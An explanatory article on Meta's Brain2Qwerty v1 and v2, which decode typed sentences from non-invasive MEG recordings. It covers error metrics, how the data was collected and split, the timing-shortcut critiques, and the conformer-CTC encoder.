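# Brain2Qwerty v2: Meta's system for decoding typed sentences from brain recordings made outside the skull

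## What is Brain2Qwerty v2, and what does it measure?

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a research system that uses recordings of a person's brain activity to work out which sentence they are typing. The recordings are made outside the head, so the method needs no surgery. A volunteer types while sitting under a scanner that registers the faint magnetic fields produced by active brain cells. A chain of neural networks converts those recordings into text without any information from the keyboard.

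Meta announced Brain2Qwerty v2 on June 29, 2026 and posted a paper about it on its website the same day. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy et al., 2026) reports an average word error rate of 39% across nine volunteers, or roughly four wrong words in ten. The best volunteer's error rate was 22%.

The work comes from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where the neuroscientist Jean-Rémi King leads brain-decoding research that goes back several years, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The paper has twelve authors. Road to VR's *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* has the fullest list of their institutions: the French public research bodies CNRS, Inria and CEA, several universities in and around Paris and one in Lille, the Adolphe de Rothschild Foundation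 Hospital, and the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL) in San Sebastián, Spain, which recorded the volunteers for the first version.

The stated aim is to restore communication to people who have lost the ability to speak or move after a brain injury. Surgeons can already do this for a few of them by placing electrodes in or on the brain, but such operations are hard to offer widely. Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), presents a method without surgery as a way to reach more of the "millions of people who suffer from brain lesions that prevent them from communicating." No such patient took part in the study; all nine volunteers were healthy and moved their fingers normally.

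### Recording the brain from outside

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. These fields come from the small electric currents that nerve cells pass. A single cell's field is far too weak to detect through the skull, but when many thousands of neighboring cells that point the same way are active together, their fields add up to enough for a very sensitive instrument to detect.

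MEG's great advantage is speed. The magnetic fields reach the sensors with no appreciable delay, so the only limit is how often the scanner takes a reading. *DECOMEG*, the public description of the version 1 data, reports that the scanner had 306 channels and took 1,000 readings a second. Someone typing five keys a second leaves 200 milliseconds between keystrokes, so such a scanner takes about 200 readings per channel for every letter.

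The signal is also extremely weak. According to Road to VR, the Earth's magnetic field and the fields around phones and power lines are millions of times stronger, and they would drown it out without shielding. A conventional MEG scanner is therefore a large installation. The volunteer sits in a room with metal walls that keep out external magnetism, with their head in a rigid helmet full of sensors that liquid helium cools to near absolute zero. For version 1, the team used a special keyboard with silver springs, because ordinary steel parts would have disturbed the recording.

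The readings are also blurred, because the sensors sit centimeters away from the cells and each one registers a mixture of fields from many patches of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Different patterns of activity inside the head can produce identical readings outside it, so the readings alone can't show exactly which cells were active. Brain2Qwerty only needs the readings from around the time someone types an E to differ often enough from those for a T. A neural network can learn these differences from many thousands of examples without anyone knowing exactly where in the brain they arise.

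Electroencephalography (EEG) is older and more familiar than MEG. It measures the same brain activity, but as voltages, through electrodes on the scalp. The skull conducts electricity poorly and blurs those voltages, whereas magnetic fields pass through bone almost unchanged. *Myovox* (2026), a technical report on reading speech from the muscles of the face, describes EEG as cheap and portable, and MEG as "far cleaner" but dependent on a cooled machine the size of a room. Version 1 of Brain2Qwerty was tested with both and, according to The Decoder, got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG. The comparison is a little rough because only five of the 35 volunteers did both kinds of recording, but so wide a gap is hard to explain by differences between the groups. Version 2 uses only MEG.

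By contrast, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method behind most published pictures of brain areas "lighting up," shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, but not precisely when. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity over seconds. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) points out that every word within a window of several seconds affects each fMRI image, which prevents a decoder from picking out single words. The problem is worse for typing, because a quick typist can finish a short sentence in that time.

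Implants avoid the blur by recording from inside the skull. Some are arrays of fine electrodes that a surgeon inserts into the cortex to record individual cells or small groups of them. Others are thin sheets of electrodes that lie on the brain's surface, a method called electrocorticography. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, lists both kinds, including a speech system with four arrays inside the cortex and another system with 253 channels on its surface. The implant closest in purpose to Brain2Qwerty is the one in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026). Two people with paralysis tried to move their fingers as if typing, and a decoder turned the attempts into keystrokes on a QWERTY layout. Implants require brain surgery, which carries risks of bleeding and infection.

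### Decoders and their error rates

In this field, a decoder is a model that predicts what a person typed, said or heard from a brain recording. It learns from stretches of recording paired with the matching text. Because the recordings are noisy, most decoders that produce sentences also use a language model, a statistical model of text alone that assigns probabilities to what might come next after a given set of words. If the brain signal points weakly to "a cup of tez," the language model makes "tea" by far the most likely reading. But it can also supply a plausible word that nobody typed, so for any such system it is important to know how much the language model contributes to the final result.

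The usual score for the final text is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the decoder's sentence with the correct sentence in whatever way gives the fewest errors, and then computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of words missing from the output (deletions), I the number of extra words (insertions), and N the number of words in the correct sentence.

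Suppose that someone types "my sister will bring the red bicycle home on friday" and the decoder produces "my sister will being the bicycle home on a monday." The best alignment looks like this:

| Correct | my | sister | will | bring | the | red | bicycle | home | on | – | friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | my | sister | will | being | the | – | bicycle | home | on | a | monday |
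| Error | | | | S | | D | | | | I | S |

There are two substitutions, one deletion and one insertion, and the correct sentence has ten words, so the WER is (2 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 40%. This is close to Brain2Qwerty v2's average of 39%, so the invented sentence roughly shows how much an error rate like this can distort a sentence. A reader would learn that the sister is bringing a bicycle home but would get the day wrong.

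Meta's announcement gives the result as "word accuracy," which is 100% minus the word error rate. An error rate of 39% and an accuracy of 61% are the same finding, as are the 22% and 78% for the best volunteer. The term is slightly misleading because extra words also count as errors. In the example, seven of the ten words are correct, but the added "a" lowers the word accuracy to 60%. With enough extra words, the error rate can exceed 100% and the accuracy can fall below zero.

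In its announcement, Meta compares its 61% with "the 8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods." An accuracy of 8% is an error rate of 92%, and The Decoder mentions an earlier fMRI study with word error rates of 92 to 94%, so that study is probably Meta's point of comparison. If so, much of the contrast comes from Meta's choice to compare its system with one that uses fMRI, a slow recording method.

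The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters instead of words. In the bicycle sentence, turning the correct text into the decoded text takes ten single-character changes, counting spaces: one to change "bring" to "being," four to drop "red" and a space, two to add "a" and a space, and three to change "friday" to "monday." The correct sentence has 51 characters, so the CER is about 20%, half the word error rate. The CER is usually lower because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. Version 1's 29% is a character error rate and version 2's 39% is a word error rate, so a reader comparing them could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the system had become worse.

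Even two word error rates may not be comparable. *Myovox* notes that a decoder choosing from a short list of words or phrases can have a much lower error rate than one that must handle any sentence, because its task is easier. "Accuracy" also means different things in different papers. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which decoders identify which of fifty words a volunteer heard. An answer counts as correct if the right word is among the decoder's ten best guesses, so random guessing scores 20%. The organizers' reference decoder scores 73% for one volunteer with an unusually large amount of data, but this figure is not comparable to Meta's 61%.

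### What Meta released

Meta published the full training code for both versions of Brain2Qwerty along with the announcement. Its Basque partner, BCBL, published the brain recordings behind version 1 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The dataset is about 262 gigabytes and contains MEG and EEG recordings from 35 healthy adults who typed Spanish sentences, with a log of each keystroke and its timing. The license allows noncommercial reuse. *DECOMEG* notes that the public copy omits data that could directly identify the volunteers: their anatomical brain scans, the videos of the sessions and of head position, and the eye-tracking data.

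The release did not include the version 2 recordings, which came from nine people typing English. DoNews' *Meta发布非侵入式脑机接口Brain2Qwerty v2* (2026), a short item from June 30, says they will be released once a journal has formally accepted the paper. A language model wrote that item, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what Meta and BCBL released. At the end of September, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) still cited the version 2 paper as a preprint, a paper posted without waiting for a journal. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a journal version or of the data.

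Some reports said the data was already available in July. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* correctly said that the code for version 2 was on GitHub, but wrongly said that the training data could be downloaded from Hugging Face, where the recordings belong to version 1. The article also describes version 2 as working with EEG or MEG and gives character error rates of 29% and 65% as if they were part of the new results.

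The two versions are easy to confuse because *Nature Neuroscience* published the version 1 paper in June 2026, more than a year after the preprint and in the same month that Meta announced version 2. News about the two has overlapped since then. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips* (Dolan, 2026), published on November 25, was still about version 1. An article is usually about version 1 if it mentions Spanish sentences, 35 volunteers, EEG or a 29% character error rate, and about version 2 if it mentions English sentences, nine volunteers or a 39% word error rate.

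Outsiders cannot check the headline figure of 39% by retraining version 2 on its own data, because those recordings have not been released. They can use the code to see how Meta trained the system, and they can run it on the older Spanish recordings, which hold about an hour of typing per person, compared with ten hours for version 2. Version 1 has had some outside scrutiny. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* describes a test in which the researchers replaced the MEG signal with artificial signals that contained no brain activity but kept the timing of the keystrokes. Character accuracy, with every character given equal weight, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected by chance. The first system was therefore getting most of its information from the brain and little from the rhythm of the typing. Outsiders cannot run a comparable test of version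 2 on its own recordings until Meta and its partners release them.

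## How did the first version work, and why did it need the time of each keystroke?

Meta's team posted its first paper on Brain2Qwerty, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in February 2025. It described a network that predicted which keys volunteers were pressing from MEG or EEG recordings of their brains. *Nature Neuroscience* published a revised version of the paper on June 29, 2026, the day Meta announced Brain2Qwerty v2. The publication date comes from Frontier's index entry for the journal paper, *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026).

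Two earlier Meta projects supplied much of the design, although both decoded language that people heard or read rather than produced. In 2023 Alexandre Défossez and colleagues trained a network to match brain recordings with the speech a person was hearing. The right clip was among the network's top ten matches up to 41% of the time, but the network could only pick from a set of clips that included the right one. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction. Its network still needed the start time of each word. It took three seconds of recording from that point, predicted a string of numbers that represented the word's meaning, and chose the closest match in a vocabulary. With a vocabulary of fifty words, its first choice was right 20% of the time.

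Typing suited this approach well because a keyboard logs each letter and exactly when it was typed, and finger movements produce clear signals in the parts of the brain that control the hands.

### The experiment

The 35 volunteers were healthy, right-handed native Spanish speakers who could type without looking. The researchers tested this skill by having candidates type spoken words on a keyboard hidden under a cardboard box, and accepted those with at least 80% accuracy. Twenty people did the main task with EEG and twenty with MEG, including five who did both. Metal interfered with one MEG recording, which left 19 people in the MEG group.

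In each trial, a Spanish sentence of five to eight words appeared on a screen one word at a time, in capitals, with each word visible for about half a second. A cross followed for 1.5 seconds. When it disappeared, the volunteer typed the sentence from memory, without adding accents or correcting mistakes. During typing, the screen showed only a small black square that turned ten degrees with every keystroke. If the screen had shown the typed letters, the volunteer's eyes would have followed them from left to right, and a decoder might have learned from signals linked to those eye movements.

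The paper gives a recording time per volunteer of 0.93 hours for MEG and 0.88 for EEG. Some press reports said each volunteer spent about 20 hours in the scanner, a figure that probably comes from the group totals of 21.5 hours for MEG and 17.7 for EEG. A few people did come back. According to *DECOMEG*, two MEG volunteers appear in the data under two subject numbers and one under three.

Even the totals overstate the time spent typing. Lévy and colleagues report about 5,100 sentences for MEG, each taking an average of 5.7 seconds to type, or roughly eight hours in all. The rest of the time must have gone on reading, waiting and pauses. This probably also explains the paper's oddly low typing speed of 152 characters a minute, which Dolan repeats. A sentence had about 38 characters, so typing one in 5.7 seconds means about 400 characters a minute, whereas dividing all the characters by all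 the recording time gives about 150.

### From half a second of signal to a sentence

For each keystroke, the software cut out a half-second window of the recording, from 200 milliseconds before the key press to 300 milliseconds after it. The team had already filtered out fluctuations faster than 20 cycles a second and reduced the scanner's 1,000 readings a second to 50. Each MEG window therefore held 25 readings from each of 306 sensors, or 7,650 numbers.

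To test how much the recordings revealed about typing, the researchers trained linear classifiers, simple models based on a weighted sum of the sensor readings, on one instant at a time. The classifiers were best at telling left-hand from right-hand keys 40 milliseconds after the press, with 74% accuracy for MEG and 64% for EEG. Accuracy for the exact key peaked at 22% for MEG and 16% for EEG, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common character.

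Brain2Qwerty does much better by working in three stages, which use the whole window, then the whole sentence, and finally knowledge of Spanish spelling.

The first is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a signal to detect recurring patterns. It combines the sensors' signals according to their positions on the head, and one layer has separate settings for each volunteer because brains and head positions differ. The network condenses each window into 2,048 numbers.

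Next, a transformer processes the results for all the keystrokes in a sentence together. It can use each keystroke to help interpret the others, so a clear signal for one letter can help identify an unclear one nearby. For each keystroke, it gives a probability to each of 29 options: the 26 letters, the space, any number, and any other character.

The last stage is a 9-gram model, which predicts each character from the few before it. The team built it from the Spanish Wikipedia. The software adds its score to the transformer's:

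score(c) = log p(c | brain signal) + α × LM(c | preceding characters)

Here c is a candidate character, LM is the language model's score for it, and α sets how much that score counts. The team tried a range of values for α and chose 5. The software keeps the 30 best partial sentences as it moves from left to right, so a letter that looks doubtful at first can still be chosen if the following letters fit it well.

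One of the best-decoded sentences shows what each stage adds:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Sentence typed | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |
| Convolutional network alone | LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS |
| With the transformer | LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS |
| With the language model | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |

After the transformer, five of the 31 characters are still wrong, but the words are close enough to real Spanish for the language model to repair them. Across all correctly typed characters, the error rate was 52% with the convolutional network alone and 38% with the transformer added.

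The system could also correct typing errors. When one volunteer typed EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS, the system produced the intended EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). Lévy and colleagues credit the language model, but the type of mistake may also have helped. Nearly all the wrong letters are one key to the left of the right ones, as if the typist's right hand had shifted, so the fingers were probably making almost the usual movements from the wrong starting position.

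### Results, and how they changed

The team trained one model for all the volunteers in each group, using 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for checking progress and 10% for the final test. Similar sentences always went into the same portion, so the model could not score well by memorizing all or most of a sentence that another volunteer had typed.

The figures in the journal differ somewhat from those in the preprint:

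| Character error rate | Preprint (2025) | Journal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, average | 32% | 29% |
| MEG, best volunteer | 19% | 18% |
| MEG, worst volunteer | 45% | 47% |
| EEG, average | 67% | 65% |

The amount of data did not change. Frontier gives the same 193,000 MEG characters and 146,000 EEG characters for the journal version as the preprint does. The most likely explanation is that the team retrained the model with some adjustments. The website i-SCOOP, which uses the journal's error rates, reports that training took about 18 hours on one type of graphics processor, while the preprint gives 12 hours on another. This is weak evidence, because i-SCOOP's article mixes up the two versions of Brain2Qwerty in places. Retraining would also explain why the worst volunteer's result got slightly worse while the average improved.

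The difference between MEG and EEG is far larger than the effect of any of these changes. In the preprint, even the worst MEG volunteer had a lower error rate than the best EEG volunteer, whose rate was 61%. Some of the gap may come from the equipment, since the MEG scanner had 306 channels and the EEG cap had 64.

The researchers also compared Brain2Qwerty with EEGNet, a small network that is popular in brain-computer interface research. With MEG, EEGNet's error rate was 2.25 times Brain2Qwerty's in the preprint and 2.5 times in the journal version. Both ratios imply an error rate of about 72% for EEGNet, so the gap grew because Brain2Qwerty improved. The comparison slightly favors Brain2Qwerty, because EEGNet has no layer that adapts to each person and the team trained it on everyone's data together. With EEG, EEGNet's error rate in the preprint was only 1.14 times Brain2Qwerty's, because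 the signal was too poor for a better network to help much.

These error rates also apply to a narrow range of language. The preprint describes using 128 different sentences, with a vocabulary about as large as the 372 words in an implant study. If every session used the same 128 sentences, as the description suggests, each final test covered only about 13 of them, typed many times by different people. The system did much worse on words that were not in the training sentences, getting 68% of their characters wrong without the language model. It decoded the letters Z, K and W, which are very rare in Spanish, no better than chance.

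### Why the keystroke times mattered

Brain2Qwerty v1 took the time of each keystroke from the keyboard's log and cut a window of the brain recording around it. It therefore didn't have to find the keystrokes in the recording, which made the task easier in several ways.

Every half-second window of the recording contained a key press 200 milliseconds from its start, so the network could learn what the signal for an E looks like at fixed moments before and after the press. Without the time of each keystroke, the network would have to recognize that pattern wherever it occurred and separate it from the signals of neighboring keystrokes. At 400 characters a minute, keystrokes are only about 150 milliseconds apart, so each window covers about three of them.

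The log also set the number of characters in the output. Thirty-one keystrokes gave 31 windows, and so 31 characters. The system could get a letter wrong, but it couldn't skip a keystroke or count one twice. A decoder that works from a continuous recording has to distinguish SILLA ("chair") from SILA by a slightly longer stretch of similar finger activity, and an early mistake can cause errors in the letters after it.

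A practical device would not have this log, because the people who need it are paralyzed and press no keys. A second model could instead detect when someone is trying to act. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* cites a 2021 implant study that did this for attempted words. Training would also be difficult, because the decoding model learns from examples in which both the time and the identity of each character are certain. Lévy and colleagues conclude that their setup is unsuitable for people with locked-in syndrome, who can move almost no muscles and cannot do a typing task.

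Version 1 was also too slow for conversation. Its transformer and language model worked on whole sentences, so even with the timing problem solved, it could not have produced any text until the person had finished typing.

### What overlapping windows can give away

Known times can also help a decoder in a way its designers did not intend. In September 2026, Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones of the University of Oxford showed this for d'Ascoli and colleagues' method for decoding words people hear or read.

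That method cuts a three-second window at the start of every word and passes all the windows in a sentence to the network together. Suppose one word starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.3. The first window runs from 10.0 to 13.0 seconds and the second from 10.3 to 13.3, so the two share 2.7 seconds of recording, shifted by 0.3 seconds. To find the shift, one slides one window along the other until they match, which means choosing the d that minimizes

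Σ (xᵢ[n + d] − xᵢ₊₁[n])²

where xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are the two windows and the sum runs over all the sensors and all the readings n that they share. The shift is the time between the starts of the two words, which is usually close to the length of the first one. "The" is short and "yesterday" is long, so a network can rule out many words from their length without learning anything from the brain.

Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this with recordings of a volunteer who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. The network had to identify the fifty most common words, so random guessing would score 2%. With real MEG it scored 22.3%. When the researchers replaced the recording with an artificial signal unrelated to the words, but cut it at the same times, the score was 22.0%. A network that received only the intervals between words scored 22.9%. When the network had to decode each window of real MEG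 separately, its score fell to 9.5%, still above chance.

The effect appeared again in 32 other volunteers and in two other datasets. It casts doubt on an important result from d'Ascoli and colleagues, who found that adding a transformer to process the whole sentence improved accuracy by about 50% on average. Their data fits the new explanation. The transformer failed to help in only two of their nine datasets, and in those two every word stayed on the screen for the same length of time, so the intervals carried no information.

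The Oxford researchers' remedy, SimpleB2T, decodes each word separately, so the network never processes two overlapping windows together. It averages the predictions from several recordings of the same word and then uses a language model to find a likely sentence. On 100 short requests that a patient might make, the word error rate was 73.8% with the language model alone and no brain data, 65.6% with one recording per word, and 36.6% with five.

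SimpleB2T's 36.6% error rate is slightly lower than Brain2Qwerty v2's 39%, but its task was much easier. It chose from only 92 words, and it was given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. The volunteer heard the words rather than produced them. The researchers assembled the test sentences from separate recordings of single words, and they instructed the language model to expect a patient's request to hospital staff. With a general instruction, the error rate rose to 55.2%.

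Brain2Qwerty v1 could in principle have used a similar shortcut. Keystrokes are about 150 milliseconds apart, so neighboring half-second windows share about 70% of their readings, and the transformer receives all the windows. Typing rhythm also carries some information, since two letters typed with the same finger usually take longer than two typed with different hands. The preprint doesn't test timing alone, so the best evidence is still Jayalath and Parker Jones's test with artificial signals, in which character accuracy fell nearly to chance. That measure gives rare letters as much weight as common ones, so it could miss a shortcut that helped mainly with a few frequent keys, such as the space bar. Still, the drop was far too large for timing to explain most of the system's performance. Version 2 doesn't use windows cut around known keystrokes, so it can't use this shortcut.

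## What did the nine volunteers do, and what data did they produce?

Without keystroke times, a decoder needs many more examples to learn to find the letters in a recording. For version 2, Meta's team therefore recorded fewer people, each for much longer. According to The Decoder, the researchers say decoding without keystroke times is possible only because they had ten times as much recording per person as in version 1, and far more varied sentences.

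Each trial began with a spoken sentence, such as "cars are not allowed on this road." After a brief pause, the volunteer typed it from memory, without seeing the text. In version 1, the volunteers read each sentence on a screen, which showed them how to spell every word. Listeners have to work out the spelling themselves, and they can mishear a word or type "their" instead of "there."

The model receives only the part of the recording in which the volunteer is typing. Brain recordings of someone listening also contain information about the words, which d'Ascoli and colleagues' decoder used. If the listening part had been included, Brain2Qwerty could have decoded words from the volunteer's hearing, which would not help patients who want to say something they have not just heard. The pause before typing also gives the brain's response to the last few words some time to fade.

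Extracting the typing phase from the recording also gives the model the start and end of each sentence. The length of the extracted segment is probably a rough clue to the number of characters, since longer sentences take longer to type.

### Ninety hours of recording

The nine volunteers were each recorded for about ten hours, which matches the 90-hour total given in *Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The 22,000 sentences are also a total for the group, or about 2,400 per person. One person would have to finish a sentence every 1.6 seconds to type that many in ten hours.

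The volunteers must have spent much of their ten hours each listening and pausing, although Meta's announcement describes them as "actively typing" during that time. They produced 22,000 sentences in 90 hours, an average of one every 14.7 seconds. The sentence about cars has 33 characters, which the volunteers in version 1 would have typed in about five seconds at their average speed. If the new sentences took as long to type as the old ones, 5.7 seconds on average, the training data included about 35 hours of typing.

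The tenfold increase over version 1 applies only to each person. In total, the team collected about four times as much as before: 90 hours instead of 21.5, and 22,000 sentences instead of 5,100. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists the sizes of many other datasets, which help to put these numbers in context:

| Task and recording method | People | Total hours | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
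| Typing, Brain2Qwerty v2 (MEG) | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| Typing, Brain2Qwerty v1 (MEG) | 19 | 21.5 | about 1 |
| Listening to audiobooks (MEG) | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Listening to *The Little Prince* (MEG) | 58 | 95 | 1.6 |
| Listening to audiobooks and sentences (MEG) | 33 | 104 | 80.5 for one person, under 1 for the rest |
| Speaking and listening in Japanese (EEG) | 3 | 1,020 | 340 |
| Attempting to speak (implant) | 1 | 54 | 54 |

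Version 2's total is close to those of the largest MEG datasets in the survey, which contain recordings of people listening. Listening is easier to record, because an audiobook can play without interruption while the volunteer keeps still. The Japanese EEG dataset is more than ten times larger, probably because EEG doesn't require a room-sized scanner. The person with the implant attempted almost 11,000 sentences, over four times as many as the average volunteer typed for version 2.

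### The volunteers and their sentences

The nine volunteers were healthy and, according to *Text Without Typing*, typed in English. Meta's announcement and the abstract of the paper by Zhang and colleagues don't mention the volunteers' native language, how well they typed, or where the sentences came from.

The nine volunteers probably did the experiment in San Sebastián, where Meta's partner BCBL had recorded the volunteers for version 1. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) gives that location, citing Gizmodo. However, the article also attributes two details of version 1 to version 2, the comparison with EEG and the need for exact keystroke times, so the location may be from version 1 too. Another plausible site is a brain-imaging center near Paris that has its own MEG scanner and is run by the French research body CEA, also a partner.

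English was probably not the local language where the recordings took place, so unless the team looked for native English speakers, some volunteers may have been typing in their second or third language. People usually type more slowly and make more spelling mistakes in a foreign language, which would make the recordings harder to learn from. Native speakers might therefore do better than the reported 39%.

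If the site was San Sebastián, the scanner was probably the 306-channel one used for version 1. The exact number of channels may not matter much, because The Decoder reports that the system worked almost as well with half the sensors.

Version 2 used many more different sentences than version 1, which used about 128. There were about 2,400 if all nine volunteers each typed the same list once, or 22,000 if each had a separate list without repeats. Even the lower figure is about 19 times the number in version 1.

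Typing errors complicate the scoring, because people who can't see the text sometimes hit a wrong key and carry on. Researchers can exclude trials with errors, but then they test the system only on the cleanest typing. If they keep those trials and score the output against the typed text, every typo the language model corrects counts as an error. Scoring against the intended sentence rewards those corrections, which makes more sense for a communication aid. Meta's team probably did this, since The Decoder's examples compare the output with a "target sentence" and *Text Without Typing* describes a language model trained to produce "the correct sentence." The team may still have removed the worst trials beforehand.

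### Separating training and test sentences

A decoder's error rate means little unless the test sentences are new to it. Researchers therefore compare settings on a separate validation portion of the data. This was especially important for version 2, because the team had AI agents try many changes to the system. If the agents had chosen changes by their test scores, some of the measured improvement would have been luck.

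The team kept similar sentences together when it divided the version 1 data, and Meta's *Typing decoding*, a page about a benchmark built on those recordings, describes the same precaution. The software that groups the sentences is part of NeuralSet, Meta's general toolkit for brain data, so the team could easily have used it again for version 2. It probably did, but the page is direct evidence only about version 1.

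The precaution matters because the same sentence can appear more than once, especially if several people type from one list. Suppose one volunteer's "cars are not allowed on this road" is in the training portion and another's is in the test portion. Because the language model has already learned to write this sentence, a few correct letters from the second volunteer's brain signal may be enough for it to produce all seven words, though they would not be enough for a new sentence. The part of the system that reads the brain signal also has an advantage, because it was trained on someone making nearly the same sequence of finger movements.

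Even a modest number of repeats can distort the average error rate. For example, a system might get 50% of words wrong in new sentences and none wrong in repeated ones. If a fifth of the test sentences are repeats of about the same length as the others, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Near-repeats, such as "cars are not allowed on this street," have a similar but weaker effect, so exact matching isn't enough.

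*Myovox*, the report on reading speech from face muscles, shows how researchers can check for this problem, which they call leakage. Six of its 400 test sentences also appeared in the training data, but removing them had little effect, raising the word error rate from 18.53% to 18.75%. The report also found no cases where the language model wrote a correct sentence that was not among the candidates from the muscle signal, which would suggest that it had memorized the sentence. Leakage was still a real risk, because the part of the system that reads the muscle signal got only about 1% of words wrong on the recordings it had trained on, compared with 26% on new ones.

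Leakage could also come through Qwen3, the language model in version 2, which was pretrained on a huge amount of text before Meta's team trained it further. If the team took its sentences from a public source, some may have been in that text, however carefully the team divided its own data. The effect is probably small for ordinary short sentences, since Qwen3 would assign them a high probability even if they weren't in its training text. Sentences written for the experiment would avoid the problem.

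Each volunteer almost certainly came back for several sessions, since few people could spend ten hours in a scanner at once. In the survey's audiobook dataset with ten hours per person, the volunteers listened over ten days. Each time someone returns, their head sits slightly differently in the helmet and the background noise may have changed. If the team drew test sentences from every session, the model had already trained on other sentences recorded the same day under the same conditions. A test on recordings from a new day would be harder and closer to what a patient would need.

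*Myovox* illustrates how much one person's recordings can vary. Its data came from a single speaker and were split in the order of recording. The error rate was about nine percentage points higher on the validation sentences than on the test sentences. The gap was similar for every system tested, so the validation sentences seem to have been harder. A random split would have hidden this difference by mixing sentences from the two periods.

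### What nine typists can represent

If the team set aside a tenth of the sentences for the final test, as in version 1, each volunteer's test set contained about 240 sentences. That is enough to estimate each person's error rate to within a few percentage points. It is much less useful for predicting error rates in people outside the study, because all the sentences come from the same nine volunteers. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes that, across the field, retesting a method on the same recordings shows whether a result is repeatable, but finding out whether it holds for other people requires new participants.

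Nine volunteers are too few to rule out that the system fails for a substantial minority of people. If it failed completely for one person in ten, the chance that a random group of nine would include no such person is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If it failed for one in five, the chance would be 13%. The volunteers were not a random group, since they had to be willing and able to sit still in a scanner for ten hours. If the team used the same selection criteria as in version 1, the results don't cover left-handed people or those who type with two fingers.

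In some related work, decoding often fails completely for individual participants. The survey describes an attempt to repeat published studies that decoded silent inner speech from EEG, in which, on average, only 36% of the participants in a dataset gave results reliably better than chance. Version 2 should fail less often because decoding real finger movements with MEG is much easier, but the example shows why good results from a few people can be misleading.

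The 39% error rate also applies to people whose own recordings helped to train the system. *Text Without Typing* reports a median error rate of 66.5% when the model trained on one volunteer alone and 47.8% when it trained on all nine. Recordings from other people therefore help, which suggests that typing produces partly similar signals in different brains. Someone new might need less than ten hours of recording for useful results, but testing this would require leaving one volunteer out of most of the training and then adding that person's recordings a little at a time.

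The nine volunteers' recordings show that MEG can capture enough information from healthy people to recover much of what they type, at least when they cooperate and move their fingers normally. Patients who can't move would have to attempt or imagine the movements, and damage from a stroke or disease might change the signals. Training the system for these patients might still be easier than with version 1, because version 2 doesn't need the time of each keystroke and could learn from sentences they are asked to attempt.

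## How does version 2 turn a brain recording into a sentence, and does it do so in real time?

Version 2 takes in one continuous MEG recording, made while a volunteer types a sentence, with no markers of when keys were pressed. An encoder converts the recording into characters. An aligner groups the characters into words and represents each word in a form that a language model can use. The language model then writes the sentence.

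The volunteers' sentence "cars are not allowed on this road" makes a convenient example.

### From magnetic readings to characters

The encoder begins with convolutional layers, as in version 1, but in version 2 they run along the whole recording and turn it into a regular series of frames. Each frame is a list of numbers that summarizes a brief moment. A frame may fall during a key press, between two presses or in a pause, and the network has to detect which.

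According to *Text Without Typing*, the frames then pass through a conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution. Researchers developed it for speech recognition, where the signal is also continuous and the start of each unit is also unmarked. Attention lets each frame draw on every other frame in the sentence. Convolution combines only neighboring frames, which suits a finger movement that lasts a few hundred milliseconds. For a sense of scale, each convolution in the *Myovox* conformer covers 31 frames of 20 milliseconds, or about 0.6 seconds, which is long enough for a fast typist to make about four keystrokes.

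Conformers also work with implants. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained one on recordings from inside the cortex of a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. They tested how well a decoder could produce characters without a separate language model.

For each frame, version 2's encoder assigns a probability to every character and to a blank symbol, which means "no new character here." Training the encoder is difficult because the team knows which characters are in the sentence but not which frames they belong to. *Myovox* reports that Meta's team solved this problem with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006.

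CTC uses a simple rule to turn a series of frames into text: merge any run of identical symbols into one, then delete the blanks. With a dash for the blank, twelve frames might collapse like this:

c c – a a – – r r – s s → c – a – r – s → cars

The blank also makes double letters possible. The frames "a l l – l o w e d" collapse to "allowed" because the blank keeps the l's on either side of it from merging. Without it, the result would be "alowed."

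Many different series of frames collapse to the same text. CTC doesn't choose among them. It adds up the probabilities of all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(π₁ | x) × p(π₂ | x) × … × p(π_T | x), summed over every π that collapses to y

Here x is the recording, y is the correct text, T is the number of frames, and π is an alignment, a choice of one symbol for each frame. Training reduces the loss, −log p(y | x), which is small when the correct text has a high total probability.

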